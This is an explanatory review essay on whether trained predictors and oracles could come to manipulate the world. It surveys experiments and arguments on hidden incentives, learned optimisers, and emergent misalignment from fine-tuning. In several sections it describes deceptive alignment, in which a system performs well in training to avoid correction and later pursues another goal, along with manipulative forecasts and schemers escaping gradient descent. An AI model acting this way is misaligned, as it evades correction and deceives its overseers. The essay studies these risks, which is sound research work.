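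Krueger and colleagues' second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a reinforcement learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to its reward now but subtracts a full point at the next step, so always defecting earns −0.5 per step and always cooperating earns 0. The learner was supposed to maximize only its present reward, so it should defect. It did with an ordinary policy-gradient method, but when population-based training was added, it often learned to cooperate.

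This happened even when selection took place after every step and so used only one reward at a time. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so the method replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the first defector is penalised for its earlier defection and earns −0.5, while its copy, which has taken over a cooperator's situation, earns 0.5. The method then replaces the first defector with the copy. This cycle repeats, and defection never spreads beyond two of the five learners. Selection can therefore favour learners with good pasts even when it uses only current rewards.

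Training a learner to count only immediate rewards doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, the method behind DQN, with γ set to 0 so that later rewards counted for nothing. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. From this it can wrongly learn that cooperating brings a higher immediate reward. The failures occurred only with a particular starting memory and first situation. Otherwise, the learner always defected.

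In the third experiment, which was closer to a real product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps.

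Selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, the selected learners caused more change when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below. The audience often narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues built this drift into the simulation, so it appeared without selection too. What the experiment supports is that selection can amplify it. All three environments were also simple enough for blind copying to discover the benefits of influence, and the same might take far longer in a complicated world. But the outer loop did no planning and knew nothing about users, and adding it was enough to change what the learners did without any change to the score. (Rotating learners between copies of the environment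 removed most of the effect in the two small tests, but not on the news site.)

### Why gradient descent passed

The supervised test also shows why gradient descent didn't learn to accept error at one step for a lower loss at the next. Suppose a learner happens to predict 0.6 for the second number. At the next step, its error on the first number is zero, so that number produces no correction. In supervised learning, a low loss means there is little to adjust, and it doesn't strengthen whatever led to it. The second number still averages zero, so each update on average pulls the prediction of 0.6 back towards 0.

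Demski makes a more general version of this argument in *Partial Agency*. Suppose a network could do slightly worse on one question in order to make a later question much easier. When the later question arrives, training strengthens the parts of the network that give the easy answer, whether or not they helped make the question easy. The parts that did help performed worse on the earlier question and get no extra reinforcement for making the later one easier. Other parts can benefit from the easier question without having done worse on the earlier one, so over time they should displace the parts that manipulate. Reinforcement learning across several steps is different because it gives earlier actions credit for later results.

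Keep-or-discard selection, as in Ofer's rule, has no such protection, because each model survives or disappears as a whole. In the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Ofer later agreed that his argument did not apply to gradient descent, but thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Another commenter suggested a useful test for any training method: whether it is more likely to produce a model if that model's actions lead to high rewards in later episodes. Ofer's rule plainly is. The commenter saw no obvious reason why ordinary reinforcement learning would be, but added that being sure would take a proof.

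Hubinger agreed that population-based training rewards success across episodes, and saw this as a fault in what the developers chose to reward. He was more worried that ordinary training might produce far-sighted models anyway, because such models could be simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted this would happen with a supervised oracle. He argued that if some of the model's parameters control how far ahead it looks, gradient descent should keep reducing them as long as looking ahead makes the present answer worse.

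Hubinger replied that a reinforcement learning agent learns to plan across many steps, but training stops at the end of each episode, and nothing in the agent needs to represent that boundary. If it then works in the real world, where one episode runs into the next, it may naturally generalise by continuing to plan across episodes. Dai answered that a supervised oracle has no later steps within an episode to plan for, so it is less likely to learn to plan ahead. His argument is stronger for the simple forecasters in this section than for a language model that has also had reinforcement learning on long tasks.

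Demski also acknowledged that his argument relies on many parts of a network competing for credit, with free riders taking the benefits of manipulation. If training produced a single component that searched for good answers and planned ahead, that component would get most of the credit, and simpler parts might be unable to copy its successes.

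## Could training on fixed data still produce a system that wants to affect the world?

Training on fixed labels doesn't reward a model for influencing events, but it also doesn't fully determine what the model will do once people use it. Dai noticed that a model that only reports the label can have the same loss throughout training as one that wants to match it. People who expect capable predictors to be agents therefore consider what models the training rule might produce, not just the rule itself.

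### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system was optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers don't run a search either. But if searching helps with a task, gradient descent might find a network that runs its own search, and that network would be a learned optimiser.

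The system's objective would be whatever had worked during training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes and produced brains that care about food, company and avoiding pain. These aims helped early humans reproduce, but people now often choose not to have children.

In the simplest example, a system learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so a system that seeds doors and a system that seeks red things do equally well until they face a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Even data that shows what earns the reward may not determine which goal the system learns. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the lamp earns the reward, but a system that likes pressing buttons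 and a system that likes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, and training can't distinguish them because it compares only their behavior.

The petrol forecaster can go wrong in the same way. Shortages occurred in 20 per cent of the weeks in its archive, when nobody published a forecast, but if the town publishes a forecast q, the chance of a shortage becomes 0.2 + 0.75q. Suppose the forecaster has information on whether the town will publish, and was trained on enough accounts of past panics to predict how drivers will react. The table shows three rules it might have learned.

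| Learned rule | Forecast for archive weeks | Published forecast | Resulting chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as if nobody will read it | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give a forecast that will be accurate after people read it | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Give the forecast with the lowest expected error | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

All three rules have an average squared error of 0.16 on the archive. They differ only in weeks when the forecast matters, and the archive contains no such weeks.

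### From accuracy to control

Some alignment researchers think a very capable predictor would tend towards the last rule in the table. They argue this by starting with a simple design and trying to repair it. Suppose engineers want a system that predicts what a camera will show. If the system maximised accuracy by any available means, it would seize the camera, feed it a blank image and guard it forever, much as Ring and Orseau's agent used its delusion box.

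The engineers could instead ask what the camera would have shown if the system had given a blank answer, and score each prediction separately. But the system might still affect the world without using its answers, for instance by running computations that interfere with the hardware. Nobody knows how to write an objective that rules out every way of doing this. So the engineers instead train the system on recorded images and act on none of its outputs until training is over.

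When the training data is fixed, a system can't lower its loss through manipulation. But a sufficiently general predictor will understand that its outputs will affect events after training, and it could work out what manipulative outputs would achieve. It doesn't have to act on this knowledge. The argument that it would is that training gave it general abilities only because they improved its predictions. Long before it could seize a computer, it was making thousands of small choices every second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first and when to stop, and training shaped all of these choices to make its predictions more accurate. When it becomes able to take over more hardware, the natural way to generalise is to use that ability for accuracy too.

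The engineers also can't be sure that the system learned to pursue accuracy. It may have picked up some other aim that fitted the same data, and its behaviour could change once its abilities exceed anything seen in training. Supporters offer the whole argument as a reasonable default guess, not a proof.

The argument's weakest step is the one from choices about a computation to choices about the world. In their *AI Magazine* essay *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine a similar argument that they draw from *Dreams of Friendliness*. They imagine that a predictor contains a part that decides what to compute next, with accuracy as its goal. To pursue that goal, this part needs beliefs about the effects of its choices. So far, its choices have affected only the rest of the calculation, so a model of the calculation explains everything it has observed.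 A model in which its choices also set memory cells in a machine on Earth, and might affect things outside that machine, is more complicated but doesn't explain those observations any better.

Cohen and Hutter agree that a predictor of human behaviour must already know a great deal about Earth, including its computers, but they argue that an accurate picture of Earth includes only the choices the predictor actually makes. To plan, the predictor must also work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. That means connecting its options to one particular machine, and it has never observed that connection having any effect outside the calculation.

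This is a good reason to doubt that training would instil a habit of using the outside world, but it gives less reason to rule out a system that can reason about computers working out the connection for itself.

### Would gradient descent catch a schemer?

Critics of the argument also point out that gradient descent reaches a model through a long series of imperfect ones. A system that predicts honestly in training and manipulates people afterwards has to detect whether it is in training, and earlier versions of it will do this badly.

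Suppose the petrol forecaster has learned to announce 1 whenever it predicts that the town will publish its forecast, but it misclassifies 1 per cent of archive weeks as publication weeks. In those weeks, its expected squared error is 0.80 instead of 0.16, which raises its average loss by 0.0064. The penalty is small, but no later benefit offsets it, so gradient descent will tend to remove the cause. It could do so by making the forecaster better at recognising archive weeks, which would be worse for the town. The critics think it would be easier for the forecaster to drop this strategy than to learn to confine it to publication weeks.

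They also ask why anyone should expect this particular scheme. A model that predicted perfectly during training and only displayed a picture of a paperclip afterward would have the same training loss, yet nobody expects training to produce one.

Defenders answer that there need not be a clumsy stage. While the system is too limited to see how manipulation could help it, all it can do is predict well. By the time it understands its situation, it also understands that it should keep predicting well until it can safely do something else. Its rate of mistakes in the example is then zero throughout, so gradient descent has nothing to correct.

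This would work only if the system already had a goal that extended beyond its present forecast and became cautious as soon as it saw an opportunity. If it gained understanding gradually and became cautious only later, the critics' penalty would apply.

Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of pretence deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a 3 × 3 grid. Training rewards a system for reaching corner A, but the system has come to want corner B. It will run five times, and its engineers will correct it after each of the first two runs, but not after that. If it goes to B in the first run, they will replace its goal with A, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it will keep its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. A system that knows all this and wants to reach B as often as possible will therefore go to A until training ends.

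"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. For this to happen, the system must have a goal that extends across training updates, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the threat of correction to go away. An oracle could learn how AI training works from the texts in its archive. It is less clear where the long-lasting goal would come from, since no training example requires the oracle to care about anything later than its current answer.

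Cohen and Hutter note that the grid involves a reinforcement learner, and that Hubinger and colleagues argue only that deceptive alignment could happen. When they adapt the argument to a system trained to imitate people, they find two gaps. First, a part of a network that exists because it improves the present prediction need not believe that it will survive the next update. Second, a part that schemes would struggle to protect itself. Another part of the network must work out the correct prediction, and during training the schemer only has to approve the result. A constant "yes" could do the same job, so training should eventually replace the schemer with one, or use its parameters for something more useful.

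If the two parts share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect similar pressure to gradually remove the scheming. They compare this to a network trained both to identify the subjects of images and to name the artists in audio files. If engineers stop giving it audio, it will get worse at naming artists as its parameters adapt to images. They accept that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built. It is strongest when the scheming part is distinct from the predictor and goes unused. If one planning process both produces the predictions and holds the unwanted goal, as in the case that worried Demski, training would tend to preserve that process, and there may be no separate part to degrade.

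### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, estimate how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In their design, the predictor also estimates the harm that each of its answers could do, and ordinary software withholds answers above a set limit. They consider only catastrophes that take more than one ordinary mistake. To cause one, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. Their main result is:

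P(training gives a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their loss, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

They expect R to be tiny for geometric reasons. If a predictor answers 1,000 questions (a real one would answer far more), its errors can be represented as an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions. If a catastrophe depends on ten of those dimensions and the arrow points in a random direction, the ten will on average account for 1 per cent of its squared length. The chance that they account for 10 per cent or more is below 1 in 10^31.

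But a learned optimiser would not make its errors independently, because a single unwanted goal could produce all the coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that this pattern of errors is rare whatever produces it, and that training receives no signal about consequences that would lead it to that pattern. Much therefore depends on C, which they have not measured. They propose comparing predictors with equal losses to see whether the features that training responds to, such as gradients, also distinguish the dangerous predictors.

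They acknowledge that the geometric estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss. Behaviour that appears only when people read the answers may be such an error.

### What historical data leave open

An oracle is consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it. The term comes from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, in which Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein ask whether training on historical data would produce such an oracle. They conclude that the data doesn't determine this, because no historical example shows the oracle's own answer making a difference. Everitt and colleagues expected a supervised learner to keep acting as if its answer had no effect. Hudson and Treutlein think it may, but many rules fit the data, and the learner's behavior depends on which one it has learned.

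They consider complete consequence-blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make training favour it. They are more hopeful about myopia, where an oracle cares only about the score of its present answer, and think it at least plausible that training would produce this by default. In the comments, one of them called this more likely than not, adding that no gradient pushes towards myopia and that nobody could yet test for it. Another commenter thought a supervised oracle would so obviously be myopic that it was odd to discuss the alternatives at such length.

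Two oracles could both learn to answer every training question as well as possible and still have goals that lead them to behave very differently. An oracle that wanted to maximise its total accuracy over all time would welcome an endless stream of easy questions, while one that wanted to minimise its total error would prefer that nobody asked it anything again.

Myopia would remove an oracle's reason to steer later questions, but not its reason to influence the outcome it is currently predicting. For example, the petrol forecaster that announces 1 may care only about this week's score. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect training to produce a more honest oracle. To maximise its expected score, an oracle has to estimate the probabilities and then work out what to announce. In training, the best announcement is always the estimate itself, so the second step doesn't improve the score.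 If training favours simple models, it should favour those that skip this step and report what they believe.

A myopic oracle might also take account of copies of itself. Suppose a fresh copy answers each day's question and cares only about that day's score. One copy might reason that if it slightly distorts its forecast to make tomorrow's question easier, then yesterday's copy, which thinks the same way, has probably done the same for it. So it could gain by distorting its forecast, even though it can't change what yesterday's copy did. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training would by default produce an oracle that considers only what its answer causes, but they note that a clever oracle that also takes account of its copies would give the same answers in training.

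### Predictors that work out what they are

An oracle can't take account of its own effects unless it has some concept of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes building a system whose model of the world lacks that concept. That model could cover everything about computers and AI without connecting any of it to the system's own workings. A commenter agreed that such a system would probably avoid the usual problems with agents, but thought that nobody knew how to build one. Steve Byrnes, who wrote the proposal, later replaced it with a broader one in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, which suggests making oracles from systems that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data, as language models do in pre-training.

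In *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, Byrnes (2019) then explained how such a system might come to model itself anyway. It is built to look for patterns wherever they might improve its predictions. If it can access information about its own processing, it might detect that it tends to picture an elephant shortly after picturing a tusk. It might also have learned that some AI systems retrieve memories by association. It could infer from the resemblance that it is such a system, and from what it has learned about how people use AI that its outputs affect what it will see next. Training doesn't directly reward these conclusions, but it does reward the search for patterns that produces them.

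Self-knowledge doesn't amount to a goal, so Byrnes also had to explain why it would change the answers. His main example is a system that completes the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ...". Whatever material it names, engineers then give it journal articles about that material. Suppose the system thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the right word is "pyrite" and a 40 per cent chance that it is "hematite". Articles about pyrite are confusing, so the likeliest one it can imagine has a probability of only 0.1. Articles about hematite are clear, and the likeliest one has a probability of 0.5. If the system looks for the continuation that hangs together best, it compares:

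pyrite: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

hematite: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

It answers "hematite", partly because that answer will bring it more predictable reading. It has manipulated its own future inputs without wanting to.

A commenter pointed out that this reasoning is mistaken. Given "pyrite", the probabilities of all the possible articles add up to 1, so "pyrite" still has a probability of 0.6. A system that samples one word at a time from its probabilities will output "pyrite" 60 per cent of the time, however confusing the articles are. Byrnes accepted this, but thought a practical system might make the mistake anyway, as people do when they judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one. If a system learns that a probable event would cause an improbable one, it should raise its estimate of the improbable event. Byrnes feared that it might sometimes lower its estimate of the probable one instead.

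In Byrnes's more alarming example, a system fills a gap in a news report with a plea for help, saying that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer unless someone feeds it zeros. The plea is a poor prediction, but the zeros that follow would be very easy to predict. The commenter objected that gradient descent would penalize the plea for being wrong and would not reward it for making later inputs easier to predict. Byrnes agreed that training would not reward manipulation for its own sake, but argued that it could still emerge from several habits that are each useful, such as guessing the wider context before choosing the next word.

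His argument makes it plausible that a capable predictor would learn what it is, and experiments on language models provide evidence about how far this happens. His argument for systematic manipulation is weaker, because the errors he describes depend on a particular way of searching for answers, and he kept changing his mind about what goal, if any, the manipulation would serve.

### Predicting people who plan

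A system could also acquire agency from the content of its training data. Much of what people write records them pursuing goals, and predicting it well may require following their reasoning. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics or working out how to achieve a goal has the ability to do these things somewhere inside it.

Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it makes the system dangerous. A planning routine takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, and it produces a plan. Suppose a predictor is predicting what a factory owner will type next. Its planning routine might work out a series of emails that would get computers manufactured. The predictor uses this plan only to raise the probability of certain words, and doesn't send the emails.

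For a system that only forecasts, this seems right. It is less reassuring about a language model that generates the words it predicts, because people may connect it to a real email account. The planning routine would then be serving the goals of the person it imitates. (Whether an oracle becomes part of an agent when people act on its answers is a separate question.)

David Krueger, who led the experiments on hidden incentives, raised a related worry in 2019. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a system that learns from people might learn the simpler idea and pursue X by superhuman means. Cohen and Hutter answer that a system able to take over the world should also be able to tell human efforts from perfect ones. Even the most painstaking human work, such as making ever smaller chips, doesn't involve first seizing the planet's resources to make success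 more certain. They add that a model which acts like a person in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few would be a clumsy explanation of the data.

### Agents among the hypotheses

Christiano's argument, which he published in 2016 and which Cohen and Hutter reconstruct, applies even to a predictor that has no goal of its own. It concerns the ideal predictor inside AIXI, which gives every program that fits its observations a weight of:

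2^(−length of the program in bits)

A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times its weight.

Some short programs describe simple laws of physics that, if run for long enough, give rise to intelligent beings. Those beings might suspect that someone is making important decisions with a predictor of this kind. They could choose a world that looks important and easy to exploit, and broadcast a copy of the observations someone there would make. If the copy happened to match our data, the predictor would give their program significant weight. At a crucial moment, the beings could broadcast a deliberate error, such as instructions for building an AI that serves them. The predictor would output the error without having any goals of its own, because one of its hypotheses contained agents with goals.

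Whether this could happen depends on how heavily the predictor weights the beings' program. Cohen and Hutter argue that this program has to describe the beings, their decision to broadcast, the kinds of world they choose from, and their lucky choice of ours. A program that chose directly from the same kinds of world would need no beings, so it should be shorter. They also argue that the beings save no bits in specifying where on Earth the data were collected, because the beings have to pick that location too and are no more likely to pick the right one than the direct program is. They add that if a hidden broadcaster were the simplest explanation of our data, we ought to believe the same about our own lives.

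Their reply assumes that someone can describe the relevant kinds of world more briefly than the beings who would choose them. This isn't obvious, because a short program can run a very long calculation, in which the beings themselves might decide which worlds matter. Christiano himself thought only that the argument might hold for the AI systems people will end up building. No such system considers every program, and simulating a civilisation while making a forecast would take an enormous amount of computation. The argument mainly shows that a flawless method of prediction doesn't guarantee harmless predictions.

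### Imitating what people do

Cohen and Hutter's own argument for safety is much simpler than the ones they criticise. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training would push the system to become indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts catastrophe should have to justify every step.

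They apply this to a story by Gwern Branwen in which an AI comes to see itself as the villain of a story about superintelligence and acts accordingly. An imitator might well continue such a story. But no human author knows how to carry out a takeover, so an author can only describe one in outline, and a good imitation of the author would have no more knowledge to draw on.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a system that learns by watching a demonstrator and sometimes asks the demonstrator to act. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause it. This holds even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing and its requests for help quickly become less frequent.

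One objection is that nobody has ever been able to take over the world at will, so we can't tell from history what people would do with that power. Some would probably use it, and a faithful imitator might too if it suddenly had it. But the imitator would first have to acquire that power, and imitating human abilities gives it no special means of doing so.

For oracles, the greater limitation is that people want them to answer questions no human can answer. An imitator is safe because it resembles people, and a system that predicts experimental results better than any scientist resembles them less. Cohen and Hutter's argument also doesn't extend to a predictor that developers train further with rewards. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that developers make leading language models by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too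 far from a purely predictive base model. They find that this penalty can't be relied on to prevent unwanted behaviour.

### What each side assumes about generalisation

Expecting a supervised oracle to steer events requires several assumptions. Gradient descent, in searching for accurate predictions, must arrive at a model with a goal, and that goal must extend beyond the calculation to things the model's answers can change. The model must also get through training without a period in which pursuing the goal clumsily makes its predictions less accurate. Finally, although its answers changed nothing in the cases it saw during training, it must recognise cases in which they do and treat them as opportunities.

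Expecting the oracle to remain harmless means assuming that gradient descent tends to produce models that estimate and report, perhaps because they are simpler, and that this remains true as models become more capable. It also means assuming that the oracle will keep estimating and reporting in situations unlike any in its archive, even if it has inferred that people read its answers. A low loss on the archive supports both sets of assumptions equally well.

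## What do experiments on language models show?

Researchers have to observe trained models in situations that training didn't cover, or examine their internals, to tell whether a model just estimates and reports or has the goal of making its answers match the facts. Language models are natural subjects because they are very capable predictors and learned most of what they know from text that people had already written. But developers usually train them further before release, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

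### How developers train today's models

Pre-training on existing text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, the model may answer or add three more questions, because both occur in human writing. Developers then fine-tune the base model, training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair requests with finished answers, and the model learns to predict the words of those answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows, using scores from people, from a program that checks results, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's ratings.

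The leading systems of 2026 have gone through all these stages, and developers run them as agents. Software carries out the commands in the model's output, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. If such an agent deceives someone to finish a task, neither side of the debate about oracles should be surprised, because the agent was trained to get results. Base models, and those with only supervised fine-tuning, are much better evidence about an oracle trained on fixed labels.

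### Planning inside a text

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) studied small models trained only on prediction. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. At later positions, the model can also use the hidden states from earlier ones. It could therefore compute something that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict one ten tokens later, which the paper calls pre-caching.

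Ordinary training encourages this. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be the model's weights as it uses them at position i. The gradient of the total loss is then:

∇ℓ = Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over every i and every j ≥ i

The terms with j = i reward a computation for helping with the present token, and those with j > i reward it for helping with later ones. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models were.

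The first experiment used an artificial task that a small network can do well only by preparing in advance. At each position, the model had to apply a difficult function to each of the ten previous numbers and add up the results. Ordinary models had a loss of 0.0074, while myopic models had a loss of 1.26, the same as a model that always answers zero.

On English text the difference was much smaller. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a model that could read only the current token had a loss of 5.33. To measure how much preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary model's prediction of the next one, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier positions but used its own computation only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 lower.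 They concluded that GPT-2 mostly computes what is useful for predicting the next token, and that these computations happen to help with later tokens too. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion weights, tiny by present standards.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model looks depends on the task. On text generated by a formal grammar, the model's computation before each output carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On a puzzle that is easier to solve backwards, it also carried a good deal of information about distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

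These results show that, within a single text, gradient descent trades a little accuracy on the current prediction for accuracy on later ones. This counts against the strictest form of myopia, in which an oracle cares only about its present answer, which Hudson and Treutlein thought training might produce by default. But the effect occurs only through hidden states because, as Butlin pointed out, a predicted word can't change the text that follows during pre-training. The gradient also contains no term linking one document to the next. If each question and answer is a separate document, nothing in this kind of training rewards an oracle for making a later question easier.

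When a model generates text, the words it chooses become part of its later input, and researchers have found that it can plan those words ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. They approximated parts of the model with a replacement that is easier to interpret, made of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

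To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, and the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended the line with the injected word, usually after rewording the line to lead up to it. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) introduced simpler tests that work on many models, and showed that altering a model's internal activity could change both the rhyme it produced and its answer to a question.

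Claude 3.5 Haiku had already completed its training, so the experiment can't show at which stage it learned to plan. Pre-training alone would be enough to explain the planning. A human poet who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the middle of the line to fit, so a model that guesses the ending will predict the middle better.

Planning a line of verse is different from trying to influence the world, because the model compares possible words in order to reach another word on the same page. The workshop's solver likewise found the best number of chairs without trying to obtain more boards. To show that a model tries to influence the world, an experiment would have to find that it chooses words for their effect on what a reader does next, and chooses different words when the reader's likely reaction changes. The poems do weaken the argument that predictors are harmless because a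 system that outputs one word at a time cannot work towards a distant result.

### What models learn from bad examples

A 2025 result from Betley and colleagues bears more directly on whether fixed labels keep a model's behaviour within bounds. They used supervised training to fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. None of the answers mentioned the flaws or expressed a wish to harm anyone. Yet according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that roughly 20 per cent of GPT-4o's responses in Betley's study showed the effect, and lists an intent to destroy humanity among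 the themes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original controls, neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect.

GPT-4o had already gone through the later stages of training, so its earlier reinforcement learning might have been partly responsible. Drake and Eberstadt's experiment helps to separate the effect of that earlier training from the effect of the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned both the base version and the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on the same data. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, had another model grade the responses, and counted those that were both coherent and clearly misaligned. In some runs they adjusted all the model's weights. In others they used a low-rank method, which takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them.

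| Fine-tuning data and method | Base model, misaligned | Chat model, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, all weights | 21.25% | 22.12% |
| Good medical advice, all weights | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| Insecure code, all weights | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| Insecure code, low-rank method | 1.84% | 3.41% |

The base model trained on bad medical advice is the closest these experiments come to a purely supervised system, and it misbehaved about as often as the chat model. (It may not be perfectly pure. Drake and Eberstadt note that modern pre-training text can include material written by other, already fine-tuned models.)

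The model's outputs couldn't influence anything during this training, and the labels covered only health questions, but the model also changed how it answered questions on unrelated subjects. One assumption behind a harmless oracle is that a model trained on fixed labels learns only what the labels show, and this result means an engineer can't rely on that. The result is much weaker evidence that an oracle will seek accuracy or control. These models expressed hostile aims when answering single questions, and the tests didn't check whether they would pursue those aims over many steps. The models had also learned from harmful examples, and training on matching good advice produced almost no misalignment.

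The effect doesn't require supervised training either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which conveys far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model. They also found that training on only about 200 harmless examples made a model previously trained on insecure code behave normally again.

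Later work has found that the effect depends heavily on the model and how it is trained. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that behave well on ordinary questions after corrective training but misbehave again when a question contains cues from the harmful data. This is a small, real example of how good behaviour in testing may not continue in use, although a familiar cue triggers the change and nobody has shown that the models are deliberately waiting to misbehave.

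### Simulators and the characters they play

Bad medical advice and plans for ruling the world have little in common, but the same sort of villain might offer both. This idea fits a view, popular among alignment researchers since 2022, that a base model is a simulator. In pre-training it learns rules for how text continues, somewhat as physics gives rules for how matter moves. The laws of physics apply equally to a general planning a campaign and to a rock, and they have no goals of their own. Similarly, the model continues a prompt that opens like a general's letter with a general's plans, and a prompt that opens like a recipe with a list of ingredients. The general in the letter is an agent, but the rules that produced the letter have no goal that carries over to the recipe.

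On this reading, a base model doesn't have one utility function to look for, because its apparent goals change with the prompt. The reading also fits Butlin's view that pre-training doesn't create instrumental behaviour by itself. The comparison with physics has limits, though, because the model learns patterns in writing, and writing often departs from what happens in the world.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked for such characters inside models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found several features that correspond to badly behaved characters, including one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Some models trained by reinforcement learning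 to give bad answers wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or an "AntiGPT". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of responses misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt also examine when training brings out such a character. With the low-rank method at its smallest setting, training on insecure code made 10.4 per cent of the chat model's responses misaligned. The rate fell to 1.3 per cent as they gave the method more adjustable numbers, and almost to zero when they trained all the weights. They suggest that when training can change only a little of the network, the easiest way to fit the data is to reuse a character that might plausibly write bad code, while a network that can change more learns the narrow skill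 without the character. If so, gradient descent makes whichever change lowers the loss most easily, whatever the engineers intended.

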